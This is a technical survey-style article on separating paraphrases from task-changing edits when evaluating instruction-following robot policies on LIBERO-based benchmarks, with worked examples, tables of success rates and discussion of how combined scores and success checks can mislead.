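# Separating Paraphrases from Task Changes in Tests of Instruction-Following Systems

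## How instruction-following systems are tested

An instruction-following system is a model that receives a request in ordinary language and succeeds if it carries out that request. Examples include chatbots and robots that take typed or spoken commands. Researchers often test such systems by rewording a request and running the system again, because users will not phrase requests exactly as the developers did. However, rewording a request may also change the task.

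A simulated robot arm at a kitchen table might be given the instruction "turn on the stove". A tester can change this to "switch on the cooktop", which is a *paraphrase*, a rewording that asks for the same outcome in the same scene. The robot should still turn on the same stove, so the tester can score the trial by the same rule. The tester can also change the instruction to "put the bowl on the stove", which is a *task-changing edit*, a change of wording that asks for a different outcome. The robot now has to move a bowl, and it fails if it only turns on the stove. Counting shared words does not distinguish the two kinds of edit, because here the task-changing edit shares more words with the original ("on", "the" and "stove") than the paraphrase does ("on" and "the"). The two edits test different abilities, so a tester who pools their results into one score cannot tell from it whether a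 failure came from unfamiliar wording or from a different task.

### Robot policies and their training sentences

Most of the evidence comes from robot policies, which are models that map camera images and an instruction to robot movements. The relevant kind here is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which developers usually build on a model already trained on images and text. A VLA outputs a short list of numbers. On LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated table-top tasks, it outputs seven, according to *VLA-OS* (2025): three shift the robot's hand, three rotate it, and one opens or closes the gripper. OpenVLA, an open-source policy with seven billion parameters, produces these numbers much as a language model produces text. It divides the range of each number into 256 bins and outputs a token, the unit in which language models write, for the bin it chooses (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026,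 *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*).

Training has two stages. OpenVLA first learned from more than 970,000 recorded robot trajectories across many robots and tasks (*LIBERO-Plus*, 2025). Developers then fine-tune the policy by continuing its training on a small set of demonstrations from the setting where they want it to work. In a demonstration, a person steers the robot through the task while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Every demonstration of a task is paired with the same sentence, the *training instruction*.

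The usual method of fine-tuning is behavioural cloning, or training by imitation. At each recorded moment, the policy receives the images and the sentence and proposes a movement, and training adjusts the policy to bring that movement closer to the demonstrator's. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the benchmark, gives the quantity to minimise as the average of L(π(o; T), a), where o is the observations up to that moment, T is the task, π is the policy, a is the demonstrator's movement, and L is a measure of the error. This objective does not reward a policy for handling sentences outside the training data.

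Those data contain very few distinct instructions. LIBERO groups its tasks into suites of ten and supplies 50 demonstrations for each task. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which introduced an improved version of OpenVLA called OpenVLA-OFT, fine-tunes a separate policy on each suite. Before training, *OpenVLA* (2024) replayed all the demonstrations in the simulator and discarded those that failed, which removed 72 of the 500 for one suite and 121 for another. A policy trained on one suite is therefore trained on only ten instructions, each repeated across dozens of demonstrations. Li and colleagues point out that developers then evaluate the policy on exactly the same ten strings. *LIBERO-Plus* also includes a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on four suites together, which raises the count to forty instructions but still gives each task only one.

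Under these conditions, a policy could use a sentence merely as a label for its task. Liu and colleagues found an early sign of this in 2023. Their policies did no better with embeddings (lists of numbers that a language model computes from text) of the full task descriptions than with embeddings of bare task identifiers. Their networks were small and lacked the large-scale pre-training of a VLA, so the result does not directly apply to VLAs, but it shows that a policy can learn LIBERO tasks without using the meaning of the sentence.

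### A task as instruction, scene and success check

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that adds controlled changes to LIBERO, represents a task as a triple (l, e, G). Here l is the instruction, and e is the scene, which comprises the visual surroundings, the objects and their starting positions. G is the success check, which returns 1 if a state of the world satisfies the task and 0 otherwise. A policy's success probability on the task is the chance that G returns 1 at some moment before a time limit.

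In this notation the opening example looks as follows.

| Instruction (l) | Scene (e) | Success check (G) | Kind of edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the stove | Kitchen table | The stove is on | None |
| Switch on the cooktop | Same | The stove is on | Paraphrase |
| Put the bowl on the stove | Same | The bowl is on the stove | Task-changing edit |

A paraphrase changes l only and gives (l′, e, G). A task-changing edit changes l and G together and gives (l′, e, G′).

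Zhou and colleagues write the paraphrase in the same way, but their formula for a task change is (l, e, G′), with the instruction unaltered. Read literally, it describes a robot that is told to "turn on the stove" but is scored on whether it puts a bowl on the stove. A policy that carried out the instruction perfectly would score zero, so such a trial cannot measure instruction-following, and l has to change along with G. The formula is probably loose shorthand. In *LIBERO-Pro* (2025), the guide to the benchmark's code, the same researchers illustrate a task change with "Pick up the mug" becoming "Pick up the butter", which does change the instruction. They also describe introducing new sets of objects into the redesigned tasks. This changes e too, so a failure may be due to the unfamiliar scene.

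Their definition of G gives an exact test for a paraphrase. G takes a state and an instruction as inputs, so l′ is a paraphrase of l in a given scene if G(s, l′) = G(s, l) for every state s that the robot could bring about. If even one such state satisfies one instruction and violates the other, the instructions specify different tasks.

LIBERO's own software does not apply this test, because its success checks do not use the instruction. Each task has a description file that lists the instruction, the starting positions and the goal separately. Liu and colleagues print the file for "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it". Its goal entry has two conditions, that the top drawer is open and that the bowl is inside it, and the simulation ends when both are true. If a tester rewrites only the instruction, the goal entry stays the same. That is correct for a paraphrase, but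 if the new instruction describes a different outcome, the program still checks the old goal and gives no warning.

### The LIBERO suites and the success rate

Liu and colleagues built LIBERO to study lifelong learning, in which a robot should learn one task after another without forgetting earlier ones. It has 130 tasks, but work on VLAs mostly uses four suites of ten tasks each, and each suite varies a different part of the task. The scores in the table come from *VLA-Adapter* (2025), which collected published results for many policies.

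| Suite | What differs between its ten tasks | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Which of two identical bowls to put on the plate, as told by its location | 84.7% | 97.6% |
| Object | Which object to pick up and place | 88.4% | 98.4% |
| Goal | What to do with the same objects in the same arrangement | 79.2% | 97.9% |
| Long | Longer tasks with varied objects and skills | 53.7% | 94.5% |

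The percentages are success rates, the share of trials in which the success check returned 1 before time ran out. The example settings in *LIBERO-Pro* allow 220 simulation steps for a Spatial task, 300 for a Goal task and 520 for a Long one. Trials earn no partial credit, so a robot that grasps the bowl and drops it beside the plate scores the same as one that never moved. *StarVLA* (2026) follows the now-standard procedure of 50 trials for each of the ten tasks and reports the mean over all 500. If trials are independent, a 98% success rate over 500 trials has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. For a single task with 50 trials and an 80% success rate, the standard error is nearly 6 points, so measured differences between individual tasks are less reliable than those between suites.

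None of these scores come from reworded instructions. Zhou and colleagues report that LIBERO tests use the same instructions, surroundings, objects and success checks as the training data, with only slight changes to the starting positions. A high success rate therefore shows that a policy can repeat a learned task from a slightly different start.

Goal is the most informative of the four suites for questions about language because all ten of its tasks begin from the same scene, so only the instruction identifies the task. In Object, the items on the table differ from task to task, and a policy could in principle recognise the task from the picture alone. *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore built its paraphrase benchmark on Goal.

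Because the ten tasks share a scene, a policy that ignores the instruction behaves with the same probabilities whichever task is under test. If it completes at most one goal per trial, its chances of completing each of the ten goals add up to at most 1, so its average success rate is at most 10%. OpenVLA-OFT reaches 97.9% on Goal, so it must be using the instruction somehow, but the score doesn't show how. Ten arbitrary codes would identify the tasks just as well as ten English instructions, and a policy that had learned the instructions only as codes would get the same score. Finding out whether a policy has done this requires testing it on instructions outside the training set.

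### Earlier tests in language processing

Text researchers separated the two kinds of edit before VLAs existed. In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, Niu and Bansal (2018) used "Should-Not-Change" edits, which keep the meaning of an input, and "Should-Change" edits, which alter it. They called a model *over-sensitive* if it gives a worse or different reply after a harmless rewording, and *over-stable* if it gives the same reply after the meaning has changed.

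"Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models" showed that one model can be both too sensitive to paraphrases and not sensitive enough to changes in meaning. VHRED, a neural network that answered technical questions about the Ubuntu operating system, scored 5.94 on a measure of how well the technical verbs in its replies matched those in the human reply. Computer-generated paraphrases of the conversation cut the score to 4.25. Negating the first verb of every utterance produced a score of 6.06, which was not a statistically significant change. The score should have fallen after the negation, since advice for someone who wants to install a program rarely suits someone who does not.

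Another experiment by Niu and Bansal shows that a system can pass a paraphrase test because it ignores most of the words. Two copies of a program named DynoNet each held a private list and exchanged messages to find the one entry that both lists contained. They succeeded 94% of the time, and none of the edits that had hurt the Ubuntu models' performance lowered that rate. Niu and Bansal then replaced every word of the messages with a random one, except for the names of entities such as schools and companies, and the pair still succeeded 95% of the time. DynoNet had been using only the names, so no rewording that kept them could have hurt its performance.

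Two papers in 2020 turned these ideas into general methods. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small edits to existing test items that would usually change the right answer. One item pairs two photographs with the true statement that two similarly coloured chow dogs are face to face in one of them. Changing "two" to "three", or the dogs to cats, makes the statement false. Under a measure the paper calls contrast consistency, a model gets credit only if it answers the original item and all its edited versions correctly. Across ten datasets, models did up to 25% worse on the edited items than on the original tests. Adversarial examples are meant to change a model's answer while the right answer stays the same, and Gardner and colleagues call them "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets.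 They also warn that their method can only expose faults, because a model that passes may still fail on a similar edit that nobody wrote.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language models the way engineers test software. An *invariance test* makes an edit that should not change the model's answer, while a *directional expectation test* makes an edit that should change it in a known direction. For models that judge whether two questions are duplicates, replacing a person's name is used in both kinds of test. Replacing the name in both questions should not change the judgement, but BERT and RoBERTa, two standard models that had scored about 91% on the ordinary test, failed in 11.8% and 9.4% of cases. Replacing the name in only one question should make the pair different, and the models failed in 35.1% and 30.1% of those cases. To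 determine the correct answer, a tester therefore needs to know whether the name was replaced in one question or both.

Li and colleagues describe their robot paraphrases as invariance tests in CheckList's sense. The standard is slightly different for a robot, because success depends on the resulting state of the world, not the robot's route. When told to "switch on the cooktop", the arm may take a different path to the knob, and the trial still succeeds if the stove ends up on.

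*LIBERO-Pro* reports paraphrases and task changes in separate leaderboard columns, labelled "Semantic" and "Task". On the Goal suite, OpenVLA scores 0.98 for "Semantic" and 0.00 for "Task", although Li and colleagues' paraphrases lowered its score on that suite by 36.8 percentage points. The leaderboard also gives each policy a single total, which averages paraphrases and task changes together with moved objects, altered objects and new surroundings. OpenVLA's total is 0.52.

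## Why changing the object confuses the measurement

In every task of LIBERO's Spatial suite, the robot has to put a black bowl on a plate. Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, rewrote some of these instructions to ask for a different object on the same table, such as the ramekin, a small baking dish. The policy they tested almost always failed. The failure is hard to interpret, because replacing "bowl" with "ramekin" changes five things at once:

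- The instruction contains a different noun, which the policy may not connect with the right object.
- The visual target is different, and the bowl that the policy learned to grasp is still in view.
- The movement is different, because the ramekin has another shape and stands in another place.
- The success check has to look for the ramekin on the plate instead of the bowl.
- The task may be new to the policy. The Spatial demonstrations show a robot moving bowls, and the ramekin serves only as a landmark for saying which bowl to take.

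A paraphrase such as "grab the bowl" changes only the words. If a policy succeeds with the training instruction but repeatedly fails with the paraphrase from the same starting positions, the wording caused the failures. A failure after the change to "ramekin" can't be attributed to the wording, because any of the five changes could have caused it.

### How each change can cause a failure

A robot can pick out the right object and still fail at the movement. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, measured the two steps separately in a simulator where a robot puts one object on another. They tested a fine-tuned version of π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. On the original tasks, its gripper came close to the correct object in 99.0% of trials, and it finished the task in 47.6%. When they replaced the destination with an unfamiliar object, the gripper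 still approached the correct object in every trial, but the policy finished the task in only 24.4%. Someone who saw only the success rates might have thought the policy misunderstood the new instructions. The perfect approach rate is weak evidence that it read them, though, because these simple scenes contained little besides the object to move and its destination.

A familiar object that remains in view can also draw the robot away from the new target. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) told three VLAs to move objects that had only been in the background during training. On average, the policies touched the named object in 39.0% of trials and completed the task in 20.0%. When the researchers removed the object that the policies had learned to move in each scene and kept the same instructions, the rates rose to 64.4% and 40.0%. The familiar object had therefore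 probably caused many of the earlier failures. Some of the gain could be luck, since a robot that reaches at random is more likely to hit the right object when there are fewer objects on the table.

The same experiment shows why the success rate alone is a poor guide to what went wrong. Before the removal, π0 touched the named object in 70.9% of trials but completed the task in only 34.4%, so in more than a third of all trials it reached the right object and still failed. Even contact is an imperfect sign that the policy understood the instruction. π0 also touched the familiar object in 37.1% of trials, so it must have touched both objects in at least 8% of trials, because the two shares add up to 108%.

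Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, ruled out some of these explanations through their choice of objects. In LIBERO's Object suite, they changed the instruction to name another object that the robot could see and reach and that also appeared in the training data. The type of movement and the destination stayed the same. Across four policies, the robot still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the newly named one in only 0.5% to 13.0%. The robot rarely set out towards the new object, so an inability to make the required movement cannot explain most of these failures. The training history remains a possible cause, since the demonstrations had paired each scene with a single target.

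The results of these trials also depend heavily on the success check. The policies completed the original task in 69.5% to 95.0% of trials and the requested one in 0.0% to 11.5%. A tester who changed the instruction but kept checking for the old goal would have recorded the higher figures and concluded that the policies handled new wording well.

Scoring a new instruction by the old goal can be useful if the tester labels the result correctly. In *Beyond Appearance Shifts*, Liu, You and colleagues (2026) compared an original instruction, a paraphrase and a changed task in the same scene. For the changed task, they reported how often the policy still completed the original one. A low rate means the policy has stopped doing the old task, but a robot that never moved would also score 0%. They therefore measured success on the new task separately, and their correction method raised it from 2.3%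 to 68.5% across four object changes.

### Four idealised systems

The table illustrates the problem with the results of four imaginary systems on two kinds of paraphrase and on the object change. In this example, each scene suggests one trained task, moving the bowl, and the training data contain no demonstration of moving the ramekin.

| Idealised system | Paraphrase that keeps the word "bowl" | Paraphrase that replaces the word "bowl" | "Bowl" changed to "ramekin" | Object approached after the change |
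|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores language | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Bowl |
| Matches trained keywords | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Probably a bowl |
| Understands the wording but lacks the new movement | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Ramekin |
| Competent | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Ramekin |

The system that ignores language always performs the task it associates with the scene, which is correct for every paraphrase but wrong for every object change. The keyword matcher detects words from its training instructions and performs the task that went with them, so it fails when a paraphrase uses another name for the bowl. When asked for the ramekin, it may well fetch the bowl beside it, because the word "ramekin" appeared in the instruction for that task. The system that lacks the new movement interprets every instruction correctly, so it handles the paraphrases, but when asked for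 the ramekin, it reaches for it and cannot pick it up.

Testing with paraphrases alone exposes only the keyword matcher, and only if the paraphrases replace the object's name. Changing the object alone identifies the competent system but gives the other three the same score. Using both tests still cannot separate a system that ignores language from one that interprets the instruction correctly but cannot perform the movement, because both pass every paraphrase and fail the object change. To tell them apart, a tester has to record which object the robot approached.

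The results also depend on the tester's choice of tasks. In the Goal suite, "turn on the stove" and "put the bowl on the stove" are both training instructions. A keyword matcher would handle a change from one to the other perfectly, since it has learned both. Hou and Zhao noticed something similar in LangGap, where the policy tended to succeed when a changed instruction resembled one from training. A system that ignores language would do badly even on the paraphrases in Goal, because the scene does not reveal the task.

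Real policies do not fit these types neatly. The policies that Jiang and colleagues tested usually went to the old object, as a system that ignores language would. But when the researchers replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, the success rate of π0.5, a successor to π0, on the Object suite fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. Simple classifiers could also recover the name of the requested object from the policies' internal activity with high accuracy. The words therefore affected the policies, but seldom changed which object they chose.

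A policy may also interpret a paraphrase correctly and still act wrongly. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compared the movements policies produced for a paraphrase with their movements for each training instruction. The closest match was the correct task more often than chance. The paper attributes the remaining failures to the part of the network that generates movements, because the correct task information was still present after the part that processes language. The success rate alone would not distinguish such a policy from one that only matches keywords.

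### What a combined score hides

Combining the two kinds of edit in one score loses even the information the separate scores provide. A hypothetical test suite has 100 trials, of which 80 use paraphrases and 20 change the object. Of two systems tested on it, one ignores language, and the other uses its instructions but often fails when the phrasing is unfamiliar. The second system does well on the object changes because they keep the familiar sentence pattern and require tasks it has learned.

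| Invented system | Successes in 80 paraphrase trials | Successes in 20 object-change trials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores language | 76 (95%) | 0 (0%) | 76% |
| Reads, but is upset by rewording | 56 (70%) | 20 (100%) | 76% |

Both systems score 76%, although they have opposite faults. The first does not use the request, so training it on more paraphrases would not help. It needs training in which the same scene calls for different actions. The second already changes its action when the task changes, but it needs training with varied wording.

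The total also depends on the mix of paraphrases and task changes, so the tester's choice of how many of each to write would decide which system looked better. The system that ignores language would lead by 85.5% to 73% if 90% of the items were paraphrases, but trail by 47.5% to 85% if half were.

Real systems can also swap ranks in this way. In *One Word, Different Action*, Liu, Yang and Lei (2026) asked text-only language models to follow an instruction by choosing from a fixed list of objects or actions. They separately scored *decision invariance*, which requires the same correct choice before and after a paraphrase, and *decision sensitivity*, which requires a correct choice both before and after a change of task. All four models scored higher on invariance. The models only had to name their choice, so a failure to move cannot explain the difference.

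OLMo-2 scored 81.4% on invariance and 66.7% on sensitivity, against 75.5% and 69.6% for Mistral-7B. In a combined score, OLMo-2 would therefore rank higher if paraphrases made up more than about a third of the items, and Mistral-7B would rank higher otherwise. The gap in sensitivity is under three points and may be due to chance, but the ranking would still depend on the mix of items.

*LangGap* reports that π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of trials on the original LIBERO tasks and 21.4% on the new ones, and its results table also gives a combined rate of 50.7%. The combined rate mostly reflects the decision to include 40 original tasks and 59 new ones. It isn't misleading there, because Hou and Zhao print the separate rates beside it.

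### The dispute over LangGap

Kim and colleagues, whose LIBERO-Para benchmark contains only paraphrases, say that LangGap conflates "task-level semantic changes with linguistic variation" because it alters the intended behaviour, for example by changing which object to grasp. In their comparison of benchmarks, they mark LangGap as having no control over paraphrasing.

Hou and Zhao call their items "genuinely different tasks—not paraphrases" and chose them because a policy can pass a paraphrase test without reading the instruction. LangGap therefore pairs each scene with several tasks, as LIBERO's Goal suite does, so that only the instruction tells the policy which to perform. Hou and Zhao also checked in the simulator that the robot could grasp each new object and reach each new location, and that the software could detect success.

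The design is sound for that purpose, because LangGap tests whether the robot moves the ramekin when a user asks for it. The conflation that Kim and colleagues describe occurs when someone reads a LangGap score as a measure of robustness to paraphrase, which Hou and Zhao do not claim it is. It would be equally mistaken to read a high score on a paraphrase benchmark as evidence that a policy would respond to a different request.

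The criticism applies more strongly to some of the conclusions in *LangGap*. Hou and Zhao describe their edits as "semantic perturbations" and treat failures on them as failures to understand language. Their simulator checks show that a robot can perform each task, but not that the policy had learned how. When they fine-tuned the policy on a single new task, its success on that task rose from 3.75% to 90%, which they attribute to memorisation. Training on one task with one instruction gives a policy no practice in telling instructions apart, so the gain suggests that the policy had not learned the behaviour, whether or not it understood the words. A low LangGap score shows that a policy does not carry out the new instruction, but finding out why requires further measurements, such as which object the robot approached.

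### Opposite conclusions from the same benchmark family

Three extensions of LIBERO have produced claims about language that cannot all hold for the same policies, because a policy that completely ignores its instruction would not do worse when the instruction is reworded. *LIBERO-Plus* reports that models "tend to ignore language instructions completely". Kim and colleagues found that paraphrases lowered success by 22 to 52 percentage points, and concluded that policies match surface wording. Zhou and colleagues report severe sensitivity to minimal paraphrasing, but also that a policy moved in nearly the same way after they replaced its instruction with a string of random letters.

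*LIBERO-Plus* uses a task change to explain a result about paraphrases. Rewording the instructions lowered success by 25.3 points on average, the second-smallest drop among seven kinds of disturbance. The paper considers three explanations: the policies might generalise well across wordings, match a few keywords, or make little use of language. To decide between them, the researchers removed the instruction in one test and changed the requested object in another, replacing "alphabet soup" with "tomato sauce" in both the instruction and the goal. In the second test, success fell almost to zero, and the paper concludes that the policies had been robust to rewording because they ignored language.

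The near-zero success rates after the object change do not show whether a policy ignored the instruction, because a policy that understood the request but lacked the movement would also have scored near zero. Recordings of the trials are better evidence, since they show robots still fetching the original object, as a system that ignores language would. But the researchers made these changes in the Object suite, where the scene can give away the trained task, so the result does not support the claim that VLAs in general ignore language. The paper also reports that rewording cut OpenVLA's success from 76.5% to 26.8%, which could not have happened if OpenVLA ignored its instructions.

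The average drop is also a weak basis for calling policies insensitive to language. It combines a loss of 49.7 points for OpenVLA with a loss of 15.6 for OpenVLA-OFT. Its rank among the seven disturbances also depends on how strongly the researchers applied each one. If they had moved the camera less, the effect of rewording would have looked larger by comparison.

Zhou and colleagues treat a policy's collapse after a paraphrase as a sign of memorisation, but they also attribute stable performance under changed instructions largely to overfitting. If success and failure on a paraphrase both count as evidence of memorisation, the paraphrase test cannot distinguish a policy that memorises from one that understands.

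Li and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to differences in how much each policy needs the instruction on each suite. Without that information, a developer who accepted the headline claim in *LIBERO-Plus* would try to make a policy use its instruction, while one who accepted the conclusion of Kim and colleagues would train it on more names for the same objects.

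## When two instructions ask for the same task

A tester needs a rule for telling paraphrases from task changes. Whether two instructions set the same task depends on the scene as well as their meaning, because robots act in particular scenes and programs score them on particular outcomes. Two instructions with different meanings can set the same task in one kitchen and different tasks in another, so the obvious rule, that a paraphrase has the same meaning as the original, isn't enough.

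### Three standards of sameness

*Equal meaning* is the strictest standard. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, apply it to questions for text-only language models. They treat two questions as equivalent if each entails the other, and they use a language model to judge this. Instructions are neither true nor false, but we can say that one instruction entails another if every way of carrying out the first also carries out the second. If B(l, e) is the set of behaviours that carry out instruction l in scene e, then l and l′ have equal meaning when B(l, e) = B(l′, e) for every possible scene e.

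Li and colleagues gave a similar rule to the language model that screened their paraphrases of robot instructions. The model had to reject a candidate unless a competent robot would have to do exactly the same thing "in every situation". The rule excludes any new detail about order, speed or gentleness, and any rewording that creates or resolves an ambiguity. The model rejected one candidate for using "drop" where the original called for careful placement.

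*Equal reference* requires B(l, e) = B(l′, e) only in the scene where the test takes place. "The red cup" and "the cup on the left" differ in meaning, but if the only red cup is also the only cup on the left, "pick up the red cup" and "pick up the cup on the left" call for the same behaviour. The two instructions no longer call for the same behaviour if someone moves the red cup to the right.

*Equal success check* compares only outcomes. Following LIBERO-PRO's definition of a task, it treats two instructions as the same task if G(s, l′) = G(s, l) for every reachable state s. For example, *LIBERO-Plus* rewrites "push the plate to the front of the stove" as "make sure the plate ends up at the front of the stove". A robot could satisfy the new version by lifting the plate instead of pushing it, but the same check on the plate's final position works for both instructions.

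Each standard is easier to meet than the one before. Even "switch on the cooktop" and "turn on the stove" do not mean exactly the same thing, because in a kitchen with a stove and a separate cooktop they name different appliances. Linguists also recognise looser kinds of paraphrase. The Extended Paraphrase Typology, a 2018 classification that Kim and colleagues used to build LIBERO-Para, includes both habitual synonyms and substitutions that work only in context.

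For scoring a robot, two instructions ask for the same task if the same success check is right for both. If a rewording adds a requirement that the original check does not measure, a robot can pass without doing everything the user asked. If a rewording drops a requirement that the check still measures, a robot can follow the new instruction perfectly and still fail. Dropped requirements are the more serious problem for measuring how much rewording lowers performance, because they make a system look worse at handling new wording than it is.

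Another *LIBERO-Plus* rewrite of the plate instruction drops a requirement. In this version, the robot must propel the plate, described as a "flat surface used for holding food", toward "the area designated for cooking heat adjustment". A robot that pushes the plate halfway has moved it toward that area, but the original instruction requires it to reach the front of the stove. The destination is also the same only if the stove's knobs are at the front.

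### How sameness depends on the scene

Kim and colleagues give "Place the container on the cooktop" as a paraphrase of "Put the bowl on the stove". "The container" can safely replace "the bowl" only if the scene has no other container, and LIBERO's Goal scene also has a wine bottle. Most people would probably still choose the bowl, but the instruction doesn't specify it. The substitution would be a bigger problem in "put the bowl on top of the cabinet", because the same suite includes "put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet", and "put the container on top of the cabinet" could describe either task.

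To avoid such clashes, Kim and colleagues gave the language model that screened their paraphrases a list of the objects in the scene. Their prompt allows "cupboard" for "cabinet" but rejects "dish", which could mean the plate or the bowl. *LIBERO-Plus*, by contrast, reports a trial with an instruction that used "dark-colored dish" for the target. Both choices can be right, because the colour identifies the target if the table holds only one dark dish. The robot in that trial made a real error, because it went for the cookies, which are not a dish in any sense.

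The scene can also help a listener understand an inaccurate name. Kim and colleagues' prompt for generating synonyms suggests "cup" for "bowl". If the table holds one bowl and no cups, a cooperative listener will probably work out that "cup" means the bowl. In a scene with a bowl and a mug, the same listener might well pick up the mug.

The Spatial suite has two identical black bowls, so its instructions distinguish them mainly by location. One training instruction asks for the bowl "between the plate and the ramekin" and another for the bowl "next to the ramekin". If the bowl between the plate and the ramekin is also the only one next to the ramekin, the two instructions ask for the same thing in that scene. But if the second bowl is on the ramekin's other side, "next to the ramekin" fits both bowls. A tester therefore has to look at the scene to tell whether replacing one phrase with the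 other changes the task.

### Borderline examples from the benchmarks

The table applies the three standards to rewordings from LIBERO-Para and *LIBERO-Plus*.

| Original | Rewording | Equal meaning | Equal reference in the scene | Equal success check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the stove | Carefully turn on the stove | No | No | Yes |
| Turn on the stove | The stove is still off | No | Only as a request | Only as a request |
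| Turn on the stove | Is the range hot yet? | No | Only as a request | Only as a request |
| Push the plate to the front of the stove | Before turning on the burner, push the plate to the front of the stove | No | Only if the burner is background | Only if the burner is background |
| Put the bowl on the stove | Place the container on the cooktop | No | Only if the bowl is the one container | Only if the bowl is the one container |

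Adding "carefully" to "turn on the stove" rules out some behaviours that the original instruction allows, but LIBERO checks only whether the stove is on. A sensible robot might turn the knob more slowly, but it would gain nothing and could run out of time and fail, whereas a robot that wrenched the knob round would pass. The new instruction is a fair test of whether an extra word disrupts a system's performance, but success does not show that the system understands "carefully".

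"The stove is still off" is a hint, a statement that a listener may take as a request. Kim and colleagues took the category from the linguist Susan Ervin-Tripp, whose 1976 study of American English requests gives the example "The matches are all gone". Few people would take a conventional indirect request like "Could you turn on the stove?" as a question about ability, but hints depend much more on the situation. "The stove is still off" is probably a request if the speaker is holding a pan, but may be reassurance if the speaker is about to leave the house.

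Kim and colleagues also class "Is the range hot yet?" as a hint, although it is phrased as a question. The word "yet" suggests the speaker believes the range is already on. A helpful person might answer that it is off and offer to turn it on. A VLA outputs only movements, so it cannot answer, and if it stays still, the success check records a failure.

Some indirect requests also leave out part of the task. Kim and colleagues instruct the language model not to specify the desired act when it writes questions. In their example, an instruction to place a bowl on the stove becomes "Is the bowl still sitting on the counter?", which does not mention the stove. The question would fit all four tasks in the Goal suite that involve moving the bowl, whether into the top drawer or onto the plate, the stove or the cabinet.

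A statement can be a complete request if it specifies the outcome, which matters more than the form of the sentence. One of Li and colleagues' paraphrases describes where a black bowl is and adds that "its new spot is on the plate". This isn't a command, but it gives both the object and the destination, so a listener who takes it as a request knows what to do.

Including indirect requests affects the results. Questions and hints make up 757 of LIBERO-Para's 4,092 paraphrases, and the tested policies succeeded on only about 48% of them on average, a lower rate than for any other kind of action wording. Leaving them out would make the drop in success from paraphrasing look smaller. Kim and colleagues' annotators also disagreed most about indirect forms.

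In the instruction "Before turning on the burner, push the plate to the front of the stove," *LIBERO-Plus* classes the added opening phrase as irrelevant context. That is correct if the speaker intends to turn on the burner later. But the sentence could also ask the robot to do both, and then a proper success check would require the stove to be on as well. The original check would miss the difference because LIBERO ends the trial when the plate reaches its goal, so a robot that planned to turn on the burner next would already have succeeded. A cautious system would push the plate and leave the burner alone, or ask, since heating a stove without permission is riskier than waiting.

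*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies 22 kinds of disturbance to LIBERO tasks, including one that keeps the original instruction and adds one to three distracting clauses. With one added clause, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 0.5% of trials, while π0.5 succeeded in 69%. *LIBERO-Plus* found that OpenVLA-OFT could do the Object tasks with no instruction, so confusion about which task to do is unlikely to explain its low success rate. The longer input or its format may have disrupted the policy in some other way.

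### Ambiguous and incomplete instructions

Some edits make an instruction ambiguous or incomplete, producing neither a paraphrase nor a new task. If a tester removes the location from a Spatial instruction, it might become "pick up the black bowl and place it on the plate". Either of the two black bowls fits that description, so the instruction no longer determines a single success check. "Pick up the black bowl" would be incomplete because it gives no destination.

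Chen and colleagues create such instructions deliberately by deleting attributes, such as colours, and relations, such as "next to the ramekin". They set the probability of deletion at 25%, 60% or 92%, and keep the original goal and success check in every case.

Removing words from an instruction does not always make it ambiguous. In "the top drawer of the wooden cabinet", "wooden" is unnecessary if the room has only one cabinet, so removing it leaves a good paraphrase, but removing "top" leaves the robot to guess which drawer. A tester therefore has to compare each shortened instruction with its scene before deciding how to score it.

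The table shows success rates for five of the seven policies that Chen and colleagues tested. The paraphrase column averages their three levels of synonym replacement.

| Policy | Paraphrases | Ambiguous, 25% deletion | Ambiguous, 60% deletion | Ambiguous, 92% deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 70.0% | 60.5% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 59.5% | 59.5% | 59.0% | 61.0% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 61.5% | 44.0% | 42.0% | 40.5% |
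| TBD-VLA | 66.5% | 38.0% | 40.0% | 38.5% |
| UniVLA | 54.0% | 37.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Comparing these rates with the scores on unaltered tasks would be misleading, because something in the set-up other than the alterations may have lowered all the scores on altered tasks. OpenVLA-OFT scored 92.5% on unaltered tasks, but only 64.5% with the faintest image noise in the benchmark. It is safer to compare ambiguous instructions with paraphrases. TBD-VLA did much worse on the ambiguous instructions than on the paraphrases, while OpenVLA-OFT did no worse.

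These results don't show that OpenVLA-OFT understands ambiguous instructions better. If the words fit two bowls equally well, a robot that relies on them can only guess and will pick the intended bowl about half the time. A robot that remembers which bowl it moved in that scene during training can do much better without using the words. The success rates also barely changed as the probability of deletion rose from 25% to 92%, which is hard to explain if the missing information caused most of the failures.

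Choosing an object that doesn't fit the remaining words of these instructions is an error, but when two objects fit, choosing either is reasonable, even if the tester had only one in mind. A fairer check would accept any outcome that satisfies the shortened instruction. In the example with two bowls, a robot that chose at random and always completed the movement would score 50% under the original check but 100% under the fairer one.

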